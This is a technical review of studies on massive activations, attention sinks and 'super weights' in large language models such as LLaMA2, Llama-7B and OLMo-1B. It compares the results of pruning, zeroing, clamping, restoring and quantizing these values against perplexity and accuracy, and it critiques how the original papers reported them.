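| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four values in LLaMA2-7B, or two in LLaMA2-13B, reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did not reduce performance, so the collapse comes from these particular values.

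The infinite perplexity is probably a numerical artefact, since a single token whose probability rounds to zero is enough to produce it. When Owen and colleagues repeated the test on LLaMA2-7B, they measured a perplexity of 8,115 on WikiText. This is still a collapse, though a model that assigned equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would score 32,000.

Replacing the values with their means shows that the model doesn't need them to vary from text to text. The largest value has a standard deviation of about 5.5% of its mean in LLaMA2-7B and about 1.1% in LLaMA2-13B. Removing that variation lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points.

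However, replacing a massive activation with its mean changes it very little, so the test can't show how far the value could move before the model's performance dropped. If the massive activations at a token rise and fall together, normalisation removes most of the variation. The test also fixes only the size of each activation, while its location can still depend on the text, as it does for the activation at the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B.

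The accuracy figures from the zeroing test don't show why the model collapses. Zeroing gives the token an ordinary normalised vector, which changes its key and value in every later attention head and the input to its later feed-forward blocks. The model may collapse because it loses the bias term, because attention moves to other tokens, or because the altered token passes unfamiliar content to later tokens.

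### Many models don't need them

Owen and colleagues applied the same two interventions to 18 models, one of which (OLMo-2-7B) had no massive activations. The table gives the WikiText perplexity of the other 17 when each text starts with the special beginning token.

| Model | Gated feed-forward block | Original | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | no | 64.40 | 64.30 |
| OPT-6.7B | no | 10.99 | 10.99 |
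| GPT-2 | no | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | yes | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 | yes | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-1B | yes | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Falcon-2-11B | no | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | yes | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-7B | no | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | yes | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B | yes | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | yes | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| LLaMA2-7B | yes | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | yes | 7.14 | 15,550 |
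| LLaMA-3.2-3B | yes | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | yes | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| Gemma-7B | yes | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

Six models collapsed, three were badly damaged, and the other eight changed little. Of those eight, six got worse by about 11% or less, OPT-6.7B stayed the same, and Phi-2 improved very slightly. Some of the eight got worse by more on other texts, such as PG-19, where perplexity rose from 9.87 to 11.86 in Falcon-2-11B and from 16.56 to 21.01 in Gemma-3-1B. Still, the original claim that massive activations are indispensable holds only for some models.

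Yu and colleagues list super weights for LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-7B. In another study, zeroing the massive activations ruined all three models, although the two studies may not have used the same versions of Mistral and OLMo.

The gate doesn't explain the difference, because all five models without a gate avoided a total collapse, but so did several with one. Owen and colleagues found no reliable indicator, but they noticed that massive activations tended to matter more where they appeared suddenly, stayed level and then disappeared suddenly, as in LLaMA2-7B. Gemma-7B was an exception.

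This pattern may partly reflect the method. Zeroing a value where it first appears removes it permanently only if later layers don't write it again. Falcon-2-11B builds up its massive activations in several steps through the middle layers, and in OPT and Phi-2 they accumulate gradually. Later blocks in these models could restore much of the zeroed value. A small loss after zeroing would then show only that the model can recover from the intervention, not that it doesn't need massive activations.

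Replacing massive activations with their mean did little harm in nearly all the models. The largest drops in performance came when Owen and colleagues left out the beginning-of-sequence token. In that setting, the replacement raised perplexity on C4 from 14.31 to 15.25 in Gemma-3-4B and from 24.91 to 26.75 in Gemma-3-12B. In these two models, massive activations also appear at ordinary words such as "polished" or "cold". The researchers used one mean for the first position and another for all later positions, which is probably too crude when the activations appear at such varied tokens.

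Among the older Gemma models, Gemma-7B and both Gemma-2 models had no massive activations when the beginning token was left out, and their perplexity rose sharply. Gemma-2-9B's perplexity rose from 6.38 to 122.60, but only to 7.09 when the token was kept and the massive activations were zeroed. Gemma-2-9B therefore depends on the beginning token for something besides the massive activation that first appears there, or it rebuilds the activation after the intervention. Another possible explanation is that it saw few texts without the token in training.

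### Do massive activations cause the sinks?

A massive activation and an attention sink can occur at the same token without one causing the other. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the link in Llama-3-8B by removing what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the beginning token. That token's vector normally becomes at least 100 times longer than the others, but after the removal it stayed within twice their length. The share of sink heads, defined as heads that give the beginning token at least 30% of their attention on average, fell from 85–100% to zero.

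They connect massive activations to a second effect, which they call compression. Let X be the hidden state, with one row per token. If M is the squared length of the beginning token's vector and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, then the largest singular value σ₁ of X satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other vectors line up with the first. When M is 99 times R, a single pattern accounts for at least 99% of the matrix's squared size. The inequality is correct, but it says little about ordinary tokens. One very long row is enough to make the matrix look compressed, even if all the other rows are as varied as before.

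Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, intervened more forcefully. In each of three models, Li clamped the three channels with massive activations throughout the network, holding them at zero or at the layer's median. As a control, Li clamped three random channels instead. The table shows the average share of attention on the beginning token and the cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity).

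| Model | Attention before | Attention after | Cross-entropy before | Cross-entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Clamping random channels raised cross-entropy by at most 0.18, and in Llama-3-8B it left attention unchanged to three decimal places. All three models depend on their massive-activation channels, but only Llama-3-8B needs them to maintain its attention sinks.

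Clamping may have made Llama's attention almost uniform, which casts doubt on Li's description of the effect as surgical. Li calls it surgical because each token's attention to itself and to the previous token hardly changed (from 0.047 to 0.044 and from 0.046 to 0.040). In texts of 128 tokens, the length in Li's main set-up, perfectly even attention would give similar averages, about 0.042 to the token itself and 0.035 to the previous one, with 0.042 to the first token. The entropy of the attention shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, would average about 3.88. Li reports 3.84 after clamping, up from 1.37. If the test texts were this length, most of the heads' selectivity disappeared along with the sinks.

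The GPT-2 result also seems to contradict Owen and colleagues, who zeroed that model's massive activations with almost no effect. Unlike Owen and colleagues, Li clamped the channels for every token, including tokens whose values were not massive, and at every depth, which prevented later blocks from rebuilding the massive activations. Channels in GPT-2 models can be large at all positions, so clamping them may also destroy other information.

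Li concludes that the mechanism depends on the architecture. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm and encodes position by rotating the whole of each query and key. GPT-2 and Pythia-410m use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, and Li suggests that such models maintain their sinks in other ways. The experiment is evidence that the three models differ, but comparing one Llama model with two much smaller models can't establish which design choice is responsible. Li tested only eight text sequences. Li also clamped only three channels per model, so other channels might matter for the sinks in GPT-2 and Pythia.

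Massive activations appeared two layers before the attention sinks in GPT-2 and one layer before them in Pythia-410m. If the clamping result is right, this order is not evidence that massive activations cause the sinks. Massive activations are also not necessary for sinks in general, since models trained not to have them can still form sinks.

### Limiting how tokens mix

Attention averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors could become too similar to be useful. An attention sink can slow this down. The sink's value vector is close to zero in many heads, so attending to it adds almost nothing. If 90% of a token's attention goes to the sink, only 10% is left for mixing in information from the rest of the text. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that sinks largely halt mixing in the middle layers this way.

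Li found similar evidence by calculating how strongly a head's attention pattern, applied repeatedly, could amplify differences between tokens before they faded. A value of 1 means no temporary amplification. In Llama-3-8B, the typical value rose from 1.41 to 7.44 after clamping, about the same as for randomly shuffled attention. The measure covers only attention patterns, not value vectors or feed-forward blocks, so it can't show how similar the tokens become.

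*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink token and the ordinary ones. Both are necessary on this view. If every token took 90% of its attention output from a sink with an ordinary value vector, every token would receive a large amount of that one token's content. A massive activation makes the sink token's normalised vector nearly constant, so the other tokens can receive a small or harmless constant instead.

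The paper supports this with an intervention in which removing the sink token's value vector could bring the sinks back even with the massive activations entirely suppressed. This is hard to explain if a head attends to the token only because massive activations give it a distinctive key, since removing the value vector doesn't change that layer's keys or queries. It makes more sense if an ordinary value vector passes content to the other tokens and so changes their queries in later layers. In that case, massive activations help maintain the sinks partly by keeping the sink token's content from reaching the other tokens.

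## Removing the weight and restoring the activation

Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and several other models causes a collapse even though every weight is intact. Pruning Llama-7B's super weight also causes a collapse, and it shrinks that model's massive activation by three quarters. The smaller activation might therefore account for all of the damage or only some of it. Yu and colleagues tested this with a restoration experiment.

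### The experiment on Llama-7B

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* compares the original model with a version that has the super weight removed, and with a version that has the super weight removed but the super activation restored at the layer where it first appears.

As a control, they kept the super weight and pruned the 7,000 other weights of largest magnitude.

They scored each version on seven question sets and measured its perplexity on two collections of text. Two of the question sets have not appeared earlier in this report. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible of four endings to a passage, and SciQ consists of four-option science questions. The last column of the table gives the recovered fraction calculated from their scores.

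| Test | Original | 7,000 other weights pruned | Super weight pruned | Pruned, activation restored | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.81% | 41.47% | 19.80% | 26.60% | 31% |
| ARC-Easy | 75.29% | 74.83% | 39.60% | 54.63% | 42% |
| HellaSwag | 56.93% | 56.35% | 30.68% | 56.93% | 100% |
| Lambada | 73.51% | 69.88% | 0.52% | 12.79% | 17% |
| PIQA | 78.67% | 78.51% | 59.90% | 67.95% | 43% |
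| SciQ | 94.60% | 94.40% | 39.40% | 61.70% | 40% |
| WinoGrande | 70.01% | 69.14% | 56.12% | 70.01% | 100% |
| Mean accuracy | 70.11% | 69.22% | 35.14% | 50.09% | 43% |
| WikiText-2 perplexity | 5.67 | 6.08 | 1,211.11 | 720.57 | 41% raw, 10% log |
| C4 perplexity | 7.08 | 7.57 | 763.65 | 476.23 | 38% raw, 10% log |

The control shows that losing very large weights is not always fatal. Pruning 7,000 of them lowered mean accuracy by less than one point, and accuracy on Lambada, the worst affected test, fell by 3.6 points. On WikiText-2, pruning all 7,000 raised the logarithm of perplexity by 0.07, while pruning the super weight alone raised it by 5.36, about 77 times as much.

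Yu and colleagues also measured how pruning the weight changes the model's word probabilities. Over 500 prompts from Lambada, pruning roughly doubled the probability of "the", multiplied that of the full stop by about five and that of the comma by about ten. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, whereas the pruned model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. This fits the near-zero score on Lambada, where the missing last word is usually one with a definite meaning. Yu and colleagues did not publish these probabilities for the restored model.

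The description of the restoration doesn't specify the tokens at which the activation was restored, or whether the value came from the same text or was an average. The choice of value probably matters little, since replacing massive activations with their means left LLaMA2-7B almost unchanged. The choice of tokens could matter more, because some models have massive activations at a full stop as well as at the first token.

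### How much of the damage restoration repairs

By mean accuracy, restoration recovers a little over two fifths of the loss:

(50.09 − 35.14) / (70.11 − 35.14) ≈ 0.43

Yu and colleagues report "approximately 42%" because their text gives the restored mean as 49.94. The seven scores in their table average 50.09, so the table is internally consistent, and the discrepancy hardly affects the result.

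Raw perplexity on WikiText-2 gives a similar figure:

(1,211.11 − 720.57) / (1,211.11 − 5.67) ≈ 0.41

The logarithms of the same perplexities give a much lower one:

(7.099 − 6.580) / (7.099 − 1.735) ≈ 0.10

On C4, the raw fraction is 0.38 and the logarithmic one is again 0.10.

The raw fraction is misleading when the damage is this large. The original perplexity is so much smaller than the other two that the formula reduces to roughly one minus the restored perplexity divided by the pruned one. If the original model had scored 50 instead of 5.67, the raw fraction would still be 42%. A raw fraction of 99% would suggest a complete repair, even though perplexity would still be 17.7, three times the original.

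The right scale for comparing prediction loss is logarithmic, because training minimises the negative log probability of the correct token. On this scale, doubling that probability counts the same whether it rises from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 10% to 20%. The original model gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 6. Pruning lowers this to 1 in 1,211, and restoration raises it only to 1 in 721. Pruning therefore increases the loss by about 7.7 bits per token, and restoration reduces it by about 0.75 bits.

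A model that can no longer write coherent text can still rank the options in a multiple-choice question, and accuracy depends only on that ranking. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, found an extreme case in Qwen3-MoE, a model with many alternative feed-forward blocks per layer. Without its super weights, the model wrote strings of asterisks but still scored above chance on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where Wesel compared only the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D.

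Llama-7B kept some of this ability too. Its mean accuracy after pruning, 35.14%, is about six points above guessing, although the paper describes the drop as a fall to guessing. Restoring the activation could therefore improve many rankings without bringing the model close to fluent text. Lambada, the question set most like ordinary text prediction, has the lowest recovered fraction of the seven, at 17%.

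So the accuracy figure and the raw perplexity figure are close by coincidence and don't confirm each other. About 43% fairly describes the average over these seven tests, but the figure for predicting text, the ability that visibly collapses, is about 10%.

### Two scores that return exactly

The accuracy figure also depends heavily on two of the tests. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the restored model's score equals the original model's to two decimal places, while on the other five tests restoration recovers between 17% and 43% of the loss. Without HellaSwag and WinoGrande, mean accuracy is 72.78% for the original model, 31.84% after pruning and 44.73% after restoration, and the recovered fraction of the loss drops to about 31%.

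The WinoGrande test set has 1,267 questions, according to Subramanian and colleagues. If Yu and colleagues used the same set, the original and restored models, which both scored 70.01%, each answered exactly 887 questions correctly, though not necessarily the same ones.

The match is more surprising when compared with the control. Pruning the 7,000 other weights left a model with a WikiText-2 perplexity of 6.08, but that model scored slightly below the original on both tests. The restored model's perplexity was more than 100 times higher, yet it lost nothing on either test. The two-option format doesn't obviously explain this, because PIQA also has two options per question and recovery on PIQA was only 43%.

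The match is unexplained, but it doesn't prove an error. A model can rank options well while predicting text badly, and performance on two tests might happen to depend only on what the restoration brings back. Comparing the two models' individual answers would help settle the question. Until someone does that, the accuracy result is best read as a range from about 31% to 43%. The perplexity figures don't depend on either test.

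### The two-by-two design

Yu and colleagues asked whether the super weight affects quality only through the super activation. A full test would vary the weight and the activation independently, which gives four combinations. The table lists the main models in which researchers have measured each of the three combinations that alter the weight, the activation or both.

| | Activation at its original value | Activation removed or reduced |
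|---|---|---|
| **Weight intact** | The unaltered model | LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B (Sun and colleagues); 17 models, including LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and OLMo-7B-0724 (Owen and colleagues) |
| **Weight pruned** | Llama-7B (Yu and colleagues) | Llama-7B (Yu and colleagues); OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-3-8B (Subramanian and colleagues) |

None of these models has scores for all four combinations. Llama-7B has no score for keeping the weight while shrinking the activation. For OLMo-7B-0724, Yu and colleagues examined the model's word probabilities without the super weights, and Owen and colleagues zeroed its massive activations, but neither group restored the activations after pruning.

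No one appears to have published a replication of the restoration step on a newer model. Subramanian and colleagues repeated the pruning in 2026 on five models from the directory, and Wesel pruned candidate weights in several newer models, but neither study restored an activation. The only direct measurement of how much damage restoring the activation can repair therefore comes from one model, which Meta released in 2023.

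The missing combination matters because the effects of the weight and the activation may not add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that prediction loss takes these values:

| | Activation present | Activation reduced |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight intact** | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| **Weight pruned** | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Restoring the activation in the pruned model repairs 0.5 of the 5.0 lost, or 10%. Yet reducing the activation while the weight is intact causes the whole loss. In this example the model depends on both the activation and something else that the weight supplies, and losing either one causes most or all of the loss. The 10% would be a correct measurement, but it would not mean that the activation accounts for only 10% of the weight's importance.

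There is some evidence that real models behave like this. When Owen and colleagues repeated the zeroing test of Mingjie Sun and colleagues on LLaMA2-7B, the logarithm of perplexity rose from 1.64 to 9.10, a larger rise than pruning the super weight causes in Llama-7B. But the models differ, and so do the strengths of the interventions. Zeroing removes up to four values in two channels of LLaMA2-7B, whereas pruning leaves Llama-7B with a quarter of its super activation.

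Removing the super weight leaves a quarter of the activation, so the restoration test in Llama-7B compares a full activation with one at 25% of its size. The matching experiment would keep the super weight, cut the activation to 25% at the same layer and measure perplexity. If the logarithm of WikiText-2 perplexity rose by only about 0.5, the activation would have roughly the same small effect with or without the weight. If it rose by about 5, the weakened activation would be enough to cause the collapse, and the weight would have to do something else that restoration doesn't replace.

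Testing intermediate strengths would also be informative, because the damage doesn't seem to grow in proportion to the lost activation. Yu and colleagues multiplied the super weight by factors from 0 to 3. In their plot for Llama-7B, mean accuracy at half strength still appears to be above about 69%. If the product of the weight and its neuron supplies three quarters of the activation, halving the weight removes about 37% of the activation. Most of the collapse would then happen between half strength and zero.

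Strengthening the weight made almost no difference to accuracy. At the best scaling factor, mean accuracy rose from 70.12% to 70.51% in Llama-7B and by 0.1 points or less in Llama-13B, Llama-30B and Mistral-7B. Yu and colleagues picked the factor that scored highest on these same tests, so gains this small could come from the selection alone.

### Keeping the activation exact in 8-bit models

Yu and colleagues also protected the super activation while compressing models to 8-bit arithmetic. This resembles the restoration experiment but tests something different.

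Their compression method rounds each number to one of a set of evenly spaced levels. For N bits, the spacing is

Δ = (max − min) / (2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1)

so with 8 bits there are 127 steps between the smallest and largest values. They replaced the super activation with the median value, rounded everything, and then put the super activation back at 16-bit precision. They gave each token its own spacing, so a spike affects only the rounding of the token that carries it.

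The table gives WikiText-2 perplexities. The last column is the share of the rounding loss that the method recovers, calculated from raw perplexity. Log perplexity would give nearly the same shares here because the losses are small.

| Model | 16-bit | Plain 8-bit | 8-bit, super activation kept | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 | 60% |
| Llama-13B | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.15 | 45% |
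| Llama-30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 | 45% |
| OLMo-1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | 10.23 | 84% |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 | 14% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.47 | 5.58 | 5.57 | 9% |

The paper's own percentages for the three original Llama models are higher (75% for Llama-7B, for example) because the paper counts the improvement from SmoothQuant as 100%. SmoothQuant is an established compression method that rescales every channel using sample data. The changes in Mistral-7B and LLaMA2-7B are only 0.01, the smallest difference visible at two decimal places, so their percentages are very uncertain.

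This result is useful in practice because making one exception per tensor (the array of numbers being rounded) gives much of the benefit of a more complex method. But it is weak evidence about mechanism. Under the spacing formula, the largest and smallest values always fall exactly on a level, so plain 8-bit rounding already reproduces a super activation that is the extreme value. The gain from protecting it comes largely from the other values, which get a finer spacing once the super activation no longer stretches the range.

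In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's two massive activations average 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, which gives a spacing of 32. The median magnitude is about 0.2, so nearly all the ordinary values are rounded to the same level, while the two massive ones are preserved exactly. (The rounding applies to normalised copies of these vectors, but normalisation shrinks every value by the same factor until the learned scale factors are applied.) Removing only one of the two massive activations would still leave a spacing of about 12 or 20, which could explain why protecting a single value helped LLaMA2-7B so little. For Mistral-7B, Yu and colleagues suggest instead that the learned scale factors had already suppressed the super activation.

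A large value with no function would stretch the quantization range just as much, and holding it out would bring the same kind of gain. The compression results are therefore compatible with almost any account of what the super activation does. A more informative experiment would replace the super activation with the median and never restore it, which would remove the activation while leaving the weight intact.

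The method for compressing weights has a similar problem. Yu and colleagues clipped unusually large weights, rounded the rest to 4 bits and then restored the super weight at its original precision. As they made larger blocks of weights share one spacing between rounded values, accuracy fell less than it did with plain rounding. Clipping gives ordinary weights a finer spacing, and restoring the super weight undoes the harm clipping would do to it. The comparison with plain rounding measures both changes together, so it can't isolate the benefit of restoring the super weight.

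### Retraining one row of OLMo-1B

An independent researcher repaired a pruned OLMo-1B by training it rather than by restoring a known value. The directory lists two super weights for this model, both in layer 1, which connect neurons 1710 and 8041 to channel 1764. The researcher zeroed only the weight from neuron 1710. Perplexity on part of WikiText-2 rose from 17.4 to 2,884.3, and the model completed "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean" and then repeated itself.

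The weight that stayed in place was probably still useful. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed two super weights in OLMo-1B, the logarithm of perplexity rose by 8.2, compared with 5.1 here. The tests had different starting perplexities, so the comparison is rough.

The repair added a trainable vector Δ to one row of the down projection:

W′ = W + e ⊗ Δ

Here W is the pruned matrix and e is a vector with a 1 at position 1764 and zeros elsewhere, so the product changes only row 1764. The researcher kept all the original weights fixed and trained Δ to make the damaged model's predictions match those of the original on 2% of the WikiText-2 training set, using 400 steps of two texts each. The measure of mismatch was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

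| Measure | Original | Pruned | Repaired | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 17.4 | 2,884.3 | 25.2 | 99.7% |
| Logarithm of perplexity | 2.86 | 7.97 | 3.23 | 93% |
| Divergence from the original | 0 | 5.03 | 0.37 | 93% |

The repaired model answered that Tokyo is in Japan. Its perplexity was still 45% above the original model's, a gap that is easy to miss from the raw recovered fraction of 99.7%. The training and test texts came from the same collection, so the repair may be less complete on other kinds of text.

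Row 1764 includes the pruned weight, so a vector that put the weight back would have restored the model exactly, but training found a different solution. The learned vector had about 2.6 times the norm of the original row, and the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.13. Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the repair much worse, so the repair did not come from a small group of weights.

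The researcher calls the learned vector orthogonal to the original row, which is a little too strong. The row has roughly 8,000 entries, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01.

On the logarithmic scale, retraining recovered 93% of the loss in OLMo-1B, while restoring the activation recovered 10% in Llama-7B. Both repairs act on one channel at one early layer. But Yu and colleagues restored a known activation value, whereas the retrained row had thousands of adjustable numbers and could change the channel at every token. Training also rewarded any change that improved the predictions, including changes the original weight never made. The gap between 93% and 10% therefore does not measure what the super weight does at ordinary tokens, even setting aside the difference between the models.

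The researcher did not report whether the massive activation returned. The new row can affect the rest of the model only through channel 1764. It might have combined many neurons to rebuild a large value at the first token, or made smaller changes at many tokens that compensate for the missing spike. Measuring channel 1764 at the output of layer 1 in the original, pruned and repaired models would show which happened. If the repaired model predicted well without a massive activation there, the activation would not be necessary for OLMo-1B to predict well, although the original model may still rely on it.

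## Why restoration repairs only part of the damage

Restoring the super activation in the pruned Llama-7B recovered about 10% of the lost prediction quality, measured on a logarithmic scale, and between 31% and 43% of the lost accuracy. Yu and colleagues conclude that the super weight must also affect the output in some other way. But the arithmetic of the down projection makes another route unlikely, and several more mundane explanations should be ruled out first.

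### What pruning changes, token by token

By the product formula, pruning the weight removes

δᵢ = Xᵢₖ Wⱼₖ

from channel j at each token i and directly changes no other channel. Every later difference between the two models follows from these numbers, one per token.

Writing the original value of channel j back at every token must therefore restore the model completely. Each later block would receive exactly the input it receives in the original, so the recovered fraction would be 1 on any test, apart from rounding. (This applies to a model with one pruned weight. OLMo-7B has listed super weights in four layers, so an experimenter would have to write values back in all four.)

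Any second route from the weight to the output must run through the same channel, at tokens where the experimenter did not restore the value. Yu and colleagues note that the weight affects this channel at all tokens, and they designed the experiment to find out whether its effect also runs through "activations of other tokens".

The invented example from earlier had a weight of 2, a neuron value of 400 at the first token and 0.5 at an ordinary one, and other terms that add up to 3. Suppose the text also has a full stop where the neuron's value is 120. Channel j then receives these amounts:

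| Version of the model | First token | First full stop | Each ordinary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 803 | 243 | 4 |
| Weight pruned | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Pruned, first token restored | 803 | 3 | 3 |
| Pruned, all tokens restored | 803 | 243 | 4 |
| Weight halved | 403 | 123 | 3.5 |
| Weight tripled | 2,403 | 723 | 6 |

Restoring only the first token leaves the full stop short by 240 and each ordinary token short by 1.

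The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector never depends on any other token. Once channel j is correct at that token, its keys and values match those in the original model in every later layer. If Yu and colleagues restored the first token correctly, the model had an intact attention sink there and still scored a perplexity of 721, so all of the remaining damage would have to come from the other tokens.

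Neither the paper's text nor its appendix gives the positions at which the super activation was restored. According to Wesel, the released code looks for layers where the input and output of the down projection both exceed 50, then tests the weights it finds by pruning them. Wesel's description doesn't mention restoration. The paper calls the super activation a single scalar, and its appendix places it "typically" on the first token, so the experiment most likely restored one value at that token.

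### Small changes at ordinary tokens

The many small changes at ordinary tokens may add up to serious damage. Researchers at Graphcore, a chip company, favour a similar explanation in their summary of the paper by Yu and colleagues. They take the partial recovery to mean that super weights have other, unknown effects through their contributions to other activations.

The changes are probably small. The paper's opening illustration gives the super weight a value of −1.9. At a token where neuron 7003 has a value of 0.1, pruning the super weight would shift channel 3968 by about 0.19, roughly the size of a median activation in LLaMA2-7B.

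Changes of this size in one channel usually do little harm. When Li held three random channels constant at every token and every depth, cross-entropy rose by at most 0.18 in the three models tested. In Llama-7B, the restored model's cross-entropy is 4.85 higher than the original's, about 27 times the largest of those increases. But later blocks may be unusually sensitive to channel 3968, which is not a random channel.

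The scaling experiment by Yu and colleagues is stronger evidence against this explanation. Tripling the super weight adds 2δᵢ to channel 3968 at every token, whereas pruning removes δᵢ, so tripling disturbs ordinary tokens more. Yet mean accuracy in Llama-7B appears to stay within about one point of the original when the super weight is scaled anywhere from half to triple its value, whereas the restored model lost 20 points.

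For small disturbances near a well-trained setting, the harm usually grows with the square of the disturbance, whatever its direction. Tripling the weight changes it twice as much as pruning does, so it should do about four times as much harm at ordinary tokens. If tripling did about one point of harm at most, pruning should do only a fraction of a point of harm at those tokens.

This argument has some gaps. Tripling the weight could do harm at ordinary tokens and some good at the first token, so that the two partly cancel. A later neuron might also respond to a decrease in the channel but not to an increase. The plot shows accuracy, but perplexity at triple strength would be a better test. Still, small changes at ordinary tokens probably don't explain most of the lost accuracy.

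### Other tokens with massive activations

The restoration may also have missed tokens where the change was large. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break also has massive activations, and pruning the super weight would reduce one of those activations.

The scaling results fit this explanation better. When one value already dominates a token's vector, tripling it barely changes the normalised vector, but removing most of it can change that vector completely, especially if the token has a second massive activation in another channel.

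In LLaMA2-7B, the ratio between the two massive activations is nearly the same at the full stop as at the first token, so cutting the larger one by three quarters would distort the normalised vector in the same way at both tokens. Later tokens would then have one intact sink at the start of the text and one distorted sink at the full stop.

It isn't clear that distorted massive activations at the full stop could do so much damage. When a text contains no full stop or line break, LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at only one token, so it can work without a second. But a missing sink might be harmless, while a distorted one might do damage because it still attracts attention and passes on unfamiliar content. No published experiment seems to have altered the massive activations at the full stop alone.

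We also don't know whether the original Llama-7B has massive activations at full stops. Mingjie Sun and colleagues did not examine that model. Yu and colleagues write that the super activation appears at the same position whatever the prompt, which counts against a second one at a full stop. But their search records only the largest value in each layer, so it would miss a smaller spike elsewhere.

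Even in a model with massive activations at both the first token and a full stop, the super weight may account for a larger share of one than of the other. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) found that the computation that makes some tokens' vectors unusually long differs between the first token and later ones.

Three models in the super weight directory would allow a fairly clean test, because Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations at different sets of tokens in each:

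- LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token.
- LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break.
- Mistral-7B also has them at various punctuation marks and at some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "from".

Each of these models has one listed super weight. If missed tokens explain the remaining damage, restoring only the first token should repair LLaMA2-13B almost completely and the other two less well.

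One could also plot prediction loss against position in the text. If the restoration missed the full stop, loss should be close to normal before the first full stop and jump after it. If the remaining damage comes from ordinary tokens, loss should already be high within the first sentence.

### A wrong value, or the right value in the wrong place

A restoration can also fail because it was done incorrectly. A slightly inexact value is unlikely to matter, since LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B worked almost as well with their massive activations set to average values.

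Restoring an activation with the wrong sign would be much worse. The two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B have opposite signs, and both are negative in LLaMA2-13B. A program that saved only the magnitudes and restored them as positive numbers would flip the negative activations, and the token's normalised vector would then point in the wrong direction.

The choice of layer matters too. If an experimenter restored the value one layer late, one layer would already have processed the distorted first token, and later tokens would have taken information from it. This mistake is easy to make because some papers count layers from zero and others from one.

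The restored value could also be written at the wrong position. Evaluation software often processes several texts at once and pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. If the filler comes first, a value written at position zero misses the real first token. Recovery would then vary between benchmarks for reasons unrelated to what they test. Published recovery ranges from 17% on Lambada to 100% on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which is consistent with this error but also with ordinary differences between the tests.

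There is no direct evidence that Yu and colleagues made any of these mistakes. However, they do not report the obvious check of restoring channel 3968 at every token and confirming that all the scores return exactly to their original values. If any score differed, the code would contain an error.

### An error in the published table

The restored model's scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande exactly match the original model's. Both scores could have been copied from the original model's row by mistake. They could also be real, either because restoration was complete on those two tests or because the unaltered model was run by mistake. If the scores are real, the experiment may have worked differently on those two tests than on the other five.

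The restored mean in the paper's text is lower than the mean of the seven scores in its table. For the text to be right, the scores would have to add up to about one point less than they do. Either the sentence contains an error, or at least one score changed between the writing of the sentence and the final table.

None of this would overturn the main result, because restoration also fell well short on the other five tests and on perplexity. A reporting error could change how much damage appears to remain, but it would have to affect the whole row to explain all of it.

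### Why the pruned model favours stopwords

Pruning super weights made "the", the full stop and the comma between two and ten times as probable. Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords, which are very common words that carry little meaning; they also count punctuation as stopwords. If this suppression is separate from the super weights' role in producing the activation, it might explain why restoring the activation repairs only part of the damage.

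In Llama-7B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, pruning made stopwords 2 to 5 times as probable and other words 2 to 3 times less probable. In the paper's plot for Mistral-7B, each of the ten tokens has a probability of about 4% or less, so together they have less than half of the total. Some of them, such as "J" and "T", are not stopwords. The plots therefore don't support the claim in the paper's introduction that pruning shifts almost all of the probability to stopwords.

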